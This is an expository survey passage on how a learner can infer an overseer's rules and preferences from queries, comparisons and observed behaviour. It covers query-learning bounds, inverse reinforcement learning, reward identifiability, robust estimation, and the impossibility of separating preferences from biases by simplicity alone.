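Restricting which counterexamples a learner receives can limit what it can learn. Jha and Seshia show that if memory is unlimited, a learner that always receives the smallest counterexample can learn no more than one that receives arbitrary counterexamples. A learner can learn less if every counterexample must be no larger than the positive examples seen so far. For example, if an overseer approves expenses up to a limit, every refused amount is larger than every approved one, so under this constraint the overseer could never use a refused amount as a counterexample.

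### When each answer removes only one candidate

Halving works for spending limits because they are ordered. It fails if the overseer approves exactly one of 1,024 suppliers. A question about any one supplier will probably get a no, which rules out only that supplier.

Angluin proves how many questions a learner may need by imagining an adversary, a teacher who has not yet fixed the target and whose answers rule out as few candidates as possible. Each candidate is a set containing just one of the 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits. The adversary answers no to every membership query until only one candidate remains. Each no rules out at most one candidate and is true of all the others left, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions, or 1,023 when n is 10. Equivalence, subset and disjointness queries do no better if the learner may ask only about possible targets. With a text, the first example identifies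 the target, as when one paid claim identifies the approved supplier.

Even without a hostile teacher, the learner needs about 512 membership queries on average if every supplier is equally likely to be the approved one.

A different question can reveal as much as the paid claim. Angluin notes that one superset query with a counterexample is enough. If asked "Would you refuse everyone except supplier 7?", the overseer must either confirm supplier 7 or name the supplier they do approve. *Bounds in query learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2020) gives a version with equivalence queries. If the learner may propose the empty set, which is not a possible target, the teacher must respond with the only member of the real target.

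If an overseer approves every supplier except one, approvals and refusals switch roles. Finding the exception by membership queries may again take 1,023 questions. A file of paid claims would reveal the exception only once it included all 1,023 acceptable suppliers. A single refusal reveals it immediately, as does a counterexample to "Would you approve all of them?" A rare prohibition is therefore easier to learn from an overseer who thinks to mention it than by asking about individual cases.

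Learning is easier if the learner may be wrong about a small share of cases. Angluin shows that the number of random labelled examples needed to learn a single approved string then grows in proportion to n rather than 2ⁿ. The learner soon sees the approved string if it comes up often, and a wrong guess rarely matters if it doesn't. This assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, but one payment to a forbidden supplier might be a far worse mistake than its frequency suggests.

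Spending rules can also combine the two patterns. Suppose the overseer approves only amounts from a to b dollars, because other budgets cover smaller and larger claims. A very narrow range could be almost anywhere, so the learner has to find one amount inside it before halving helps. Wang and Dughmi use such intervals as an example where membership queries do not give the exponential saving they give for thresholds.

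### Getting more from each answer

If the learner may propose any rule, it can avoid the one-at-a-time search by using a general method Angluin calls majority vote. The learner lists the N possible targets and builds a new rule that approves a case exactly when more than half of the remaining targets approve it. It asks whether this rule is exactly right. A counterexample is a case the majority rule misclassifies, so at least half of the remaining targets misclassify it too, and the learner deletes them and repeats. This takes at most log₂ N questions, which is 10 for 1,024 targets.

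With one approved supplier out of 1,024, the first majority rule approves nobody. The overseer objects by naming the approved supplier, and the learner finishes after one question. However, the method requires keeping an explicit list of all possible targets, which is infeasible in most domains, as Angluin points out. It also requires an overseer who can examine a rule that may match no policy anyone holds and find a mistake in it.

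A less demanding way to enrich an answer is to add a contrasting case to an ordinary verdict. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that asks about one case and receives its verdict and a second case with the opposite verdict. Unlike the learner of Li and colleagues, this one knows which verdict belongs to which case. If the second case is always the closest one with the opposite verdict, one question identifies a threshold. For example, the learner asks "Would you approve 60 dollars?" and the overseer replies "No, but I would approve 50."

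The same idea works for several limits at once. Suppose the overseer sets an acceptable range for each of k quantities, such as price, distance and number of nights. A learner using ordinary membership queries can find these ranges approximately with a number of questions proportional to k log(1/ε). Mansouri and colleagues show that with the closest contrasting cases, the learner needs two questions, one at each extreme corner of the space.

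The saving depends on the learner knowing how the overseer chooses the second case. If the overseer may give any contrasting case within a distance that the learner specifies, finding a threshold again takes on the order of log(1/ε) questions. Mansouri and colleagues prove that if the rule for choosing the second case is unrestricted, the two parties can use that case as a code. One question can then identify any member of a countable family over infinitely many cases, because the second case encodes the target's position in a list. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that perfect knowledge of the rule is often unrealistic outside program synthesis, where one designer may control both sides. A low question count can therefore mean that each answer carries more information, or that the two parties agreed beforehand on what the answers mean.

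### Counting comparisons in a ranking

Angluin illustrates membership queries with poker. The target is the set of ordered pairs of hands in which the first beats the second, so asking about a pair means asking which hand wins. A comparison query to an overseer has the same form, except that the overseer says whether they prefer the first option to the second.

If an overseer has a strict and consistent ranking of ten hotels, the learner can find it without asking about all 45 pairs. For example, if the overseer prefers A to B and B to C, the learner can infer that A ranks above C without asking. Ten hotels have 3,628,800 possible orders, and 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹ (2,097,152) of them, so any method needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. Inserting the hotels one by one into a ranked list, and finding each one's place by repeated halving, takes at most 25.

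This is again possible because the learner chooses the pairs. Only a direct comparison can settle the order of two hotels that are next to each other in the ranking, and there are nine such pairs. If verdicts on the 45 pairs arrive in random order, the learner must wait for the last of those nine, which on average is about the 41st verdict. The calculation assumes no ties and no circular preferences. If an overseer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, there is no ranking to find, and a method that skips the third comparison will not detect the cycle.

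### Adding questions to a record of approvals

An assistant can usually read some record of past approvals before it asks anything, and a few questions can do much more when they build on that record. In the spending band example, finding an approved amount from 1 to 1,024 dollars by asking alone may take around a thousand questions. One paid claim gives the learner an amount inside the band. The learner can then find both ends of the band with at most 19 questions, by searching downwards and upwards from that amount.

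A similar combination of queries can learn a rule with several sufficient reasons for approval. Suppose an overseer approves any claim that has a receipt and a project code, or a director's signature, or some other sufficient set of features, and that an extra feature never counts against a claim. Computer scientists call such rules monotone DNF formulas. The learner takes an approved claim and removes its features one at a time, asking after each removal whether the overseer would still approve. If the answer is no, it restores the feature. The features left at the end form one minimal reason for approval. The learner then asks whether the reasons found so far make up the whole rule. If they don't, it receives a counterexample and strips that claim down in the same way. With 20 features and three minimal reasons, this takes at most 60 membership queries and four equivalence queries, although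 there are over a million possible combinations of features.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a 2025 survey, credits this method to Valiant and Angluin. According to the survey, membership queries seem to give learners an advantage here over random examples alone, though the evidence concerns computing time and nobody has proved the advantage unconditionally.

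In Leslie Valiant's original 1984 model of learning, the learner sees random positive examples, which are cases the overseer approves, and may ask about any case (a membership query). Its rule may miss a small proportion ε of approved cases but must never approve anything the overseer would refuse. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) shows that questions make more families learnable in this model, rather than merely speeding up learning. This is consistent with the equivalence between asking and being told every verdict, because the comparison here is with positive examples alone.

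The main example is a rule that weighs several quantities against each other. An overseer might approve a business trip if a weighted total of its cost and length is low enough, with weights the assistant doesn't know. On a chart of cost against length, a straight line separates the approved trips from the refused ones. Positive examples alone are not enough to learn such a rule under Valiant's standard.

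A learner that can ask questions draws the smallest polygon that contains all the approved trips on the chart. For each corner of the polygon, it extends the two edges that meet there and adds a third line to form a triangle around the whole polygon. It then asks the overseer about the triangle's three corners. If the overseer approves all three, everything inside the triangle is also on the approved side of the line. At least one triangle passes this test, because the polygon has a corner nearest to the line and the triangle built from that corner can stay on the approved side. Three approvals can therefore confirm that every trip in the file is on the approved side, however many trips it contains.

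Hanneke and colleagues extend the method to any number of quantities. The number of approved examples then grows roughly as 1/ε, while the number of questions the overseer answers grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so most of the information comes from the record.

Some of these questions are about trips that nobody has taken, and being able to ask them matters. Wang and Dughmi compare a learner that can invent cases with one that can only pick them from a file. Suppose the cheaper trips in the file are always longer, so that the trips lie along a curve bending towards the corner where price and length are both low. For each trip, there is then a possible rule that approves it and refuses all the others. A learner that can ask only about trips in the file faces the problem of the single approved supplier, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/ε. If it can also ask about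 trips off the curve, it can locate the dividing line by repeated halving, and the number grows as log(1/ε).

Hanneke and colleagues find a related effect when every quantity is a yes-or-no feature. If the learner can ask only about cases made of such features, it can no longer learn rules that weigh them in Valiant's model from a number of examples and questions that grows moderately with the number of features. To do that, it would need to ask about intermediate cases that may make no sense to an overseer, such as a claim with half a signature. Wang and Dughmi acknowledge that researchers have long considered invented questions impractical for this reason.

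Valiant's caution can also make questions inadequate. Suppose an overseer accepts either every supplier on an endless list or every supplier except one. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no learner can meet Valiant's standard for this family, even though its complexity, by the usual measure, is the lowest a nontrivial family can have. The learner can safely approve only suppliers it has seen or asked about, because any other might be the one the overseer rejects. In a large registry, the suppliers it can approve may account for very little of the overseer's business.

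Bai and colleagues give a guarantee for every countable family, using a text and one membership query per step, but they don't bound the number of steps. *Distributional Learning of Graph Languages Generated by Fixed-Interface Clause Systems* gives a more practical guarantee for a narrower family. Its learner derives candidate rules from the graphs it has read and uses membership queries to discard false ones. If certain measures of the graphs and rules are fixed, the number of queries at each stage grows only polynomially with the size of the data.

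Questions can also help a learner that only has to produce acceptable examples. For countable families of infinite sets, a learner can do this in the limit from a text alone. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) sets a stricter standard, which requires the learner to succeed by the same deadline for every target in the family. For some families, a learner can meet this standard only if it can ask membership queries as well as see a text.

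### When answers are unreliable

All the counts so far assume correct answers. Halving is especially vulnerable to mistakes, because one wrong answer discards the true limit and no later question can recover it. If an overseer errs on each question independently with probability 10%, the ten-question search finds the right limit with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 92%, but takes 50 questions.

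Repeating a question doesn't help when the overseer makes the same mistake every time, or when the true policy is outside the family of rules the learner considers. An assistant that looks for a single spending limit will never fully fit an overseer who is stricter on Fridays. Researchers call this *agnostic* learning. The aim is to do nearly as well as the best rule in the family, even though that rule disagrees with some of the answers.

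Choosing questions still helps in the agnostic setting, but less. Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that, for every family, the leading term in the number of labels is smaller for a learner that chooses its questions than for one that receives random labelled examples. Choosing multiplies that term by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate, so if the best rule disagrees with 5% of the answers, the term is on the order of a twentieth as large. But both leading terms grow as 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted error beyond that of the best rule, so the exponential saving from halving disappears at high precision.

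*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) presents a general algorithm for choosing the questions. It needs at most on the order of log |H| times as many questions as the best possible method, where |H| is the number of rules in the family.

A moderate number of questions doesn't guarantee a moderate amount of computation. According to *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025), membership queries can speed up agnostic learning when the learner knows how cases are distributed, but not when it must cope with any distribution. The paper examines testable learning, a compromise in which the learner assumes a distribution and tests the data against it before relying on its result. Some rules depend on whether an odd or even number of k particular features are present. If these rules are as hard to learn from noisy random examples as researchers believe,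 membership queries don't make testable learning fast for any family of rules that contains them.

Richer questions can also lose their advantage when some answers are wrong. *Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification* considers rules that weigh several quantities. Earlier researchers had designed questions for such rules that reduce the number needed from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), but those designs assumed perfect answers and can again require many questions when labels are noisy. One wrong verdict can change the answer to a subset query. An overseer who would wrongly refuse just one amount up to 60 dollars answers no to "Would you approve every claim up to 60 dollars?", although 59 of the 60 verdicts behind that answer are correct.

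## What proofs show about inferring goals from behaviour

An overseer reveals preferences by acting as well as by answering questions. A learner that watches someone choose routes, hotels and meetings may be able to work out what they are trying to achieve. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The learner searches for the reward function behind the behaviour, which reverses the ordinary reinforcement learning problem of finding behaviour that scores well on a given reward function.

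A reward function can guide a system in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of self-driving cars that apply rewards inferred from expert demonstrations to new driving environments. This works only if the inferred reward is close enough to the real one, but many different rewards usually fit what an agent does in a single environment.

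### States, actions and rewards

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of a finite number of states, such as a location on a map, and takes an action, such as moving north. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

In the simplest version, a reward function R assigns a number to each state. The agent tries to get a high total, in which later rewards count for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.8, a reward of 10 counts as 8 when it comes one step later and 6.4 when two steps later. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total. The environment is everything in the model except the reward function.

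Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make an observed policy π optimal. They are the ones that satisfy the following condition for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_a is the table of probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action a, P_π is the same table under the policy π, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. The condition therefore means that the policy's next state is worth at least as much, on average, as the next state under any other action.

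These are linear inequalities, and infinitely many reward functions satisfy them. Suppose a traveller can go to a café or a park and will stay wherever they go. If they choose the café, its reward must be at least as high as the park's. Rewards of 10 and 0 fit this choice, and so do 10 and 9, or 0 and 0. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. That rule gives a single answer, but the traveller's behaviour supports the other candidates just as well.

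### Which ambiguities matter

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity that further observation can remove from ambiguity that nobody can.

Amin and Singh call the first kind *representational unidentifiability*. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes what an agent does. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They prove that no other changes have this property, so they rescale every reward function to run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The learner also has to assume that the agent prefers some states to others, because an agent that values all states equally could behave in any way.

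*Experimental unidentifiability* is the ambiguity that remains because the agent never faced a choice that would resolve it. In Amin and Singh's example, a traveller on a grid with walls always takes a shortest path to a square x. The traveller may find only x rewarding, or may also value another square, y, a little less and pass through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. The observed routes fit both explanations, however often the traveller repeats them.

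Moving the walls resolves the question. In a second grid, the traveller's route shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the traveller goes to y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

The third grid also shows roughly how much y is worth. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and the traveller stays at the chosen square, with no other rewards on the way. Reaching x takes seven steps longer than reaching y, so y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x. If the traveller still preferred x when it was 10 steps away, y could be worth at most 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of x.

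### Identifying a reward by choosing environments

Amin and Singh first consider a learner that can build any environment on a fixed set of d states and watch the agent act optimally in it. They prove that a two-stage method lets the learner find every state's rescaled reward to within ε, using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε).

In the first stage, the learner looks for the best and worst states. It arranges the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. If the agent stays in s rather than moving to s′, then s is worth at least as much as s′. One environment can test all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The learner repeats this until one candidate is left, and finds the worst state in the same way.

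In the second stage, the learner compares every other state with the best and worst states. From a state s, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. On the rescaled range, the gamble is worth 1 − α, so s is worth at most 1 − α if the agent gambles and at least 1 − α if it stays. The learner then adjusts α to repeatedly halve the range of possible values for s, as in the search for a spending limit, and does this for all the remaining states at the same time.

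With 16 states and a permitted error of 0.01, the learner needs four rounds to find the best state, four to find the worst and six to measure the others. Suppose one state is worth 0.3. The learner offers gambles worth 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.28125 and 0.296875. The agent takes the first, third and fourth and refuses the rest, so the state's value lies between 0.296875 and 0.3125. After six rounds, the midpoint of the remaining range is always within 0.008 of the true value.

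The method uses 14 environments in total, but the agent makes many more than 14 choices, because the learner sees what the agent would do in every state. The method uses 15 choices between pairs to find the best state, 15 to find the worst and 84 decisions about gambles. A human overseer who had to make each choice separately would make 114.

These choices are much like answers to questions. An overseer who decides whether to stay in s or move to s′ is in effect answering a comparison query, and one who decides whether to gamble is comparing a certain outcome with a risky one. The learner gets its information from behaviour alone, but it has arranged the situation to get that information.

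A learner that can also offer rewards of its own needs even fewer environments. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) assume that the overseer's lasting preferences combine with a known reward for the current task. A driver may want to complete a parking manoeuvre but also to be courteous to other drivers. The learner picks a reference state and lets the overseer choose, in every other state, whether to stay or move to the reference state. By varying a known bonus for staying, it can search for the value of every state at once. It does not need to find the best and worst states first, so the number of tasks grows only with log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. The bonus also reveals the scale of the overseer's rewards, because it is measured in the same units. An assistant needs to know this scale to weigh the overseer's comfort against a price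 in dollars.

### Choosing among the environments available

Amin and Singh acknowledge that expecting a learner to control an agent's environment completely is unrealistic. In a more modest version, the learner can choose only from a given collection of environments. At each step, it picks the environment that is guaranteed, whatever the agent does, to rule out the largest volume of the reward functions that still fit the observations.

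This greedy rule looks only one step ahead, but it does nearly as well as the best possible plan. Amin and Singh bound the loss from not planning ahead by using the fact that running other experiments first never increases the number of candidates an environment rules out. The greedy learner needs at most about 46 environments to come within 1% of the reduction in volume that the best plan can guarantee with 10.

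Amin and Singh tested the rule on simulated agents in a 10 × 10 grid, where the learner could place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured error as the largest mistake about any square's reward. They also tried a standard method on 100 different single mazes with various settings, and even the best combination of maze and settings had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy learner had reached about 0.97 after 16 mazes.

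Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing several mazes, and random mazes were enough for that. But an error of 0.97 is almost as large as missing one of the squares with a reward of 1, so choosing the mazes made a practical difference too. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because more mazes of the same kind added little new information.

These results assume that the agent behaves optimally and that the learner knows how each environment works. In the main version, the learner sees the agent's whole policy, though Amin and Singh also tested a version where it sees only a path. The proof for the unrestricted learner also requires that the learner can choose any environment. An assistant can suggest a different route to its overseer, but it cannot move the office walls or toss a coin to decide whether the overseer goes to the best or worst place they know.

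Ruling out as many reward functions as possible can also waste experiments on differences that hardly affect what the agent should do. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) choose environments by how much loss uncertainty about the reward could cause. Their learner assigns probabilities to reward functions. For each environment, it finds the policy with the smallest expected loss relative to the best policy for the true reward. It then obtains a demonstration in the environment where this loss is largest.

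In one test, an expert tries to reach the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. If the maze never changes, the expert always goes to the same goal, so the learner cannot find the other two. With three mazes chosen by this rule, and two demonstrations in each, the learner found all three goals and most of the lava. Random mazes did not reveal all the goals, and the expert could not solve some of them, so the learner learned nothing from demonstrations in those.

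The advantage was less consistent in simulated movement tasks. The next table shows how well the learned rewards worked in new environments, on a scale from 0 (a random policy) to 100 (the expert). Every method used 50 demonstrations.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
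| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments clearly helped in the maze and with the swimmer. Random environments did slightly better for the other two robots, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the results. Inferring a reward was not always the best approach. A system that copied the expert's actions scored 130 with the swimmer, where changes to the environment evidently mattered little, but it scored below 0 with both of the other robots.

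### Learning from environments that nobody chose

An overseer's circumstances change without the learner's intervention, for example when a road closes, prices rise or the overseer moves to another city. The learner may be able to use these changes instead of creating its own.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show when observing an agent in two environments is enough to infer its reward. They assume the agent picks higher-value actions more often, but not always. An observer can then use how often it picks each action to work out how much better one is than another. A perfectly optimal agent's choices don't provide this information. The reward in their model can depend on the action as well as the state.

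Even so, one environment leaves a great deal undetermined. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that this leads to state s′. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and λ measures how random the agent's choices are. The function v gives the value of being in each state, including future rewards. Behaviour in one environment does not restrict it at all.

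Counting the unknowns shows why. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 64 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only three independent numbers per state, or 48 in total. That leaves 16 numbers free, one for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains no matter how rich the data from that environment are.

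The underlying difficulty is telling immediate rewards from future ones. A student who takes a dull-looking statistics course may enjoy statistics, or may want the job that the course leads to. If the course stops leading to that job and the student then drops the course, the second explanation becomes much more likely.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing policies in two environments determines the reward up to an added constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments. In the example with 16 states, comparing the two policies gives 64 equations for 32 unknown state values (16 per environment). Sometimes it is enough for the two agents to discount the future differently. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same situation with two experts, who can be different people as long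 as they share a reward function.

The learner does not have to choose the environments. Similarly, asking and being told are equivalent in Gold's model, where a learner needs the right verdicts but does not have to select the examples. In both cases someone has to make sure the data are varied enough. If the two environments are nearly alike, the equations have a unique solution in principle, but small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

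Cao and colleagues contrast the two environments their method needs with the several that Amin and Singh's needs, but the methods rely on different information. Cao and colleagues need to know how often the agent takes each action, including the inferior ones, and the rule that connects these frequencies to rewards. Amin and Singh need only the agent's best actions, but each choice gives an inequality rather than an equation, so the learner has to arrange many choices to determine a value.

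Choosing the tasks also affects how quickly a learner stops making mistakes. In a second version of the problem, Amin, Jiang and Singh let someone other than the learner choose them. The learner acts for an overseer, who demonstrates the right behaviour only when the learner's policy is worse than the best by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every reward function still possible, and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake lets it cut the ellipsoid in half and enclose the remaining half in a smaller one. With 10 unknown numbers in the reward function, each mistake reduces the ellipsoid's volume by at least 4.4%.

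For d unknown numbers, this method makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. No method can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, but a learner that chooses its tasks needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations. Part of the difference arises because each task in the proof of the lower bound tests only one of the unknown numbers, while a learner that chooses its tasks can design each one to test all of them.

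The learner may also stop making mistakes without identifying the reward. If the same task comes up every day, it can keep copying one demonstration, which is good enough until the task changes. Even then, it may not need the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee good behaviour in a new one without fully identifying the reward.

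### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare observing behaviour with asking for comparisons. For each kind of data, they ask which reward functions a learner could not tell apart even with an unlimited amount of it. One kind of data is less ambiguous than another if it lets the learner tell apart every pair of reward functions that the other does, and some further pairs.

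In their model, a reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Two kinds of change to such a reward often can't be detected from behaviour. The first is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent receives an extra amount on entering a state and loses it on leaving, or gradually if it stays. After discounting, the gain and loss cancel out, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour.

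The second change alters the rewards for chance outcomes but preserves their average. Suppose a traveller takes a flight that is late half the time. Rewards of 10 for arriving on time and −2 for arriving late average 4, as do rewards of 4 for both. As long as half the flights are late, an observer can learn at most the average from the traveller's bookings. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*.

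The table gives their results for data from one environment. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is any finite part of one.

| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined | Enough to act optimally in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Behaviour with random errors of a known form | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
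| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable moves | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Always the scale and rewards for impossible moves, and in some environments much more | Not always |
| Comparisons of lotteries over trajectories | The scale, potential shaping with equal Φ in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable moves | Yes |

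A learner can infer more from noisy comparisons of fragments than from noiseless ones. Skalse and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring A to B is e^(βA)/(e^(βA) + e^(βB)), where A and B also stand for the total rewards of the two options and β is a known number. If β is 1, an overseer who prefers A 73% of the time values it about 1 unit more than B, and one who prefers it 88% of the time values it about 2 units more. An overseer who never makes a mistake would prefer A every time in both cases, so the learner would learn only which option is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. The learner must also ask about each pair many times.

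An assistant that knows only the order of an overseer's preferences may not know what to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the overseer prefers a direct flight to a train, and a train to a cancelled trip. The assistant still cannot tell whether to book the train or a flight with a 10% chance of cancellation. Asking the overseer to choose between lotteries, or risky prospects, settles such cases. Amin and Singh's gambles work for the same reason.

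Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues propose that the data are sufficient if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result for whatever the learner wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. Observing that the traveller always walks to x is sufficient if the learner only has to predict routes on the same grid, but not if a wall may move.

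Even small ambiguities can become serious when the environment changes. Rewards of 10 and −2 average 4 in the first city, as do rewards of 4 and 4 or 104 and −96. In a city where only 10% of flights are late, the three pairs average 8.8, 4 and 84. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data leave S′-redistribution open, they place no limit on the average reward of any action whose consequences differ in the new environment. This particular problem disappears if the reward cannot depend on the next state.

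Asking can help here where unlimited observation in the first city cannot. An overseer's bookings reveal only the average reward across on-time and late arrivals, but comparing the two gives the learner direct information about these outcomes. With unlimited noisy comparisons of fragments, the learner would know the reward for every move possible in the first city. But some of these comparisons are very artificial, such as comparing a single move with no move at all.

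Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together are less ambiguous than either alone if each separates some reward functions that the other does not. They suggest collecting data from several environments instead, because most sources leave similar things undetermined in a fixed environment.

Their ranking assumes unlimited data, and it can change when the overseer has little time. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how much different kinds of feedback narrow down the possible rewards in a small environment. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed them down most, because one demonstration shows that a whole series of actions beats the alternatives, while each comparison rules out rewards on only one side of a single boundary. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, since they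 can cover pairs of trajectories that no sensible agent would demonstrate.

Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their method therefore picks environments that reveal different things about the reward, then picks feedback within them that is easy to give. With the same amount of feedback, the rewards learned this way led to better behaviour in new environments than rewards learned from feedback spread uniformly. The method is designed for a teacher who selects what to show, so these results don't establish that a learner could find equally good questions without knowing the reward.

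### Acting on a partly known reward

A learner often has to act before it has resolved every ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They also criticise the test of Skalse and colleagues because it is often hard to check and gives only a yes or a no, so two reward functions fail it whether their results differ slightly or disastrously.

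Lazzati and Metelli instead consider every reward function that fits the data and choose the option whose largest possible loss across those functions is smallest. For example, the traveller's square y might be worth anything from 21% to 26% as much as x. The robust estimate is 23.5%, which can be wrong by at most 2.5 percentage points, while an arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by 5.

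A learner can also use the size of the worst possible loss to judge whether it needs more information. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, a learner estimates how strongly Alice prefers one way of driving along a road to another. The road's lanes contain objects, some of which she values more than others. The true strength is 0.39, but after six pieces of feedback, anything from −0.62 to 1.02 is still possible. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst possible error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

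The estimate happens to be fairly close to the truth, but the range includes negative numbers, so the learner does not yet know which way of driving Alice prefers. If it has to choose one for her, it has good reason to ask another question first, because the estimate could be off by as much as 0.82. If Alice isn't available, the learner at least knows how large its error could be.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers only problems where the learner estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. For these, they prove that the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The guarantee also requires that the learner has not ruled out the true reward. If Alice answers one comparison wrongly and the learner treats her answer as certain, it may discard her true reward and may then underestimate the worst possible loss.

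## What proofs show that answers leave undetermined

Gold's teacher never makes a mistake, knows everything relevant about each example, and keeps the same target throughout. Human overseers meet none of these conditions. Some of the resulting uncertainty about their preferences remains however many answers the learner collects.

### Mistakes and preferences

Suppose an overseer refuses a 60-dollar taxi fare. They may want such fares refused, or they may have misjudged this one. Random slips average out over many decisions, but people also make systematic errors, which don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it.

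A person can be described by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can fit any policy π if it is paired with the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. So even if a learner knew what the person would do in every possible situation, it could not rule out a single reward function.

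Amin and Singh could remove ambiguity by observing an agent in more environments because they assumed that the agent behaves optimally. Without that assumption, new environments only add more behaviour to explain with a planner.

In the previous section's formula for noisy comparisons, the probability of preferring A to B depends only on β(A − B), where β measures how reliably the overseer picks the better option. An overseer who picks A 73% of the time may value it 1 unit more than B and have a β of 1. Or they may value it 1 unit less and have a β of −1, which means they tend to pick the option they like less. Both accounts predict the same answers to every comparison. Researchers exclude the second by assuming, before they look at any data, that β is positive.

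A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

- The person wants nothing and follows π by rote.
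- The person wants only to do what π prescribes at each moment, and succeeds.
- The person wants the opposite of that, and always fails.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little extra code, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible account of someone's goals from one in which they want the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate than for wine.

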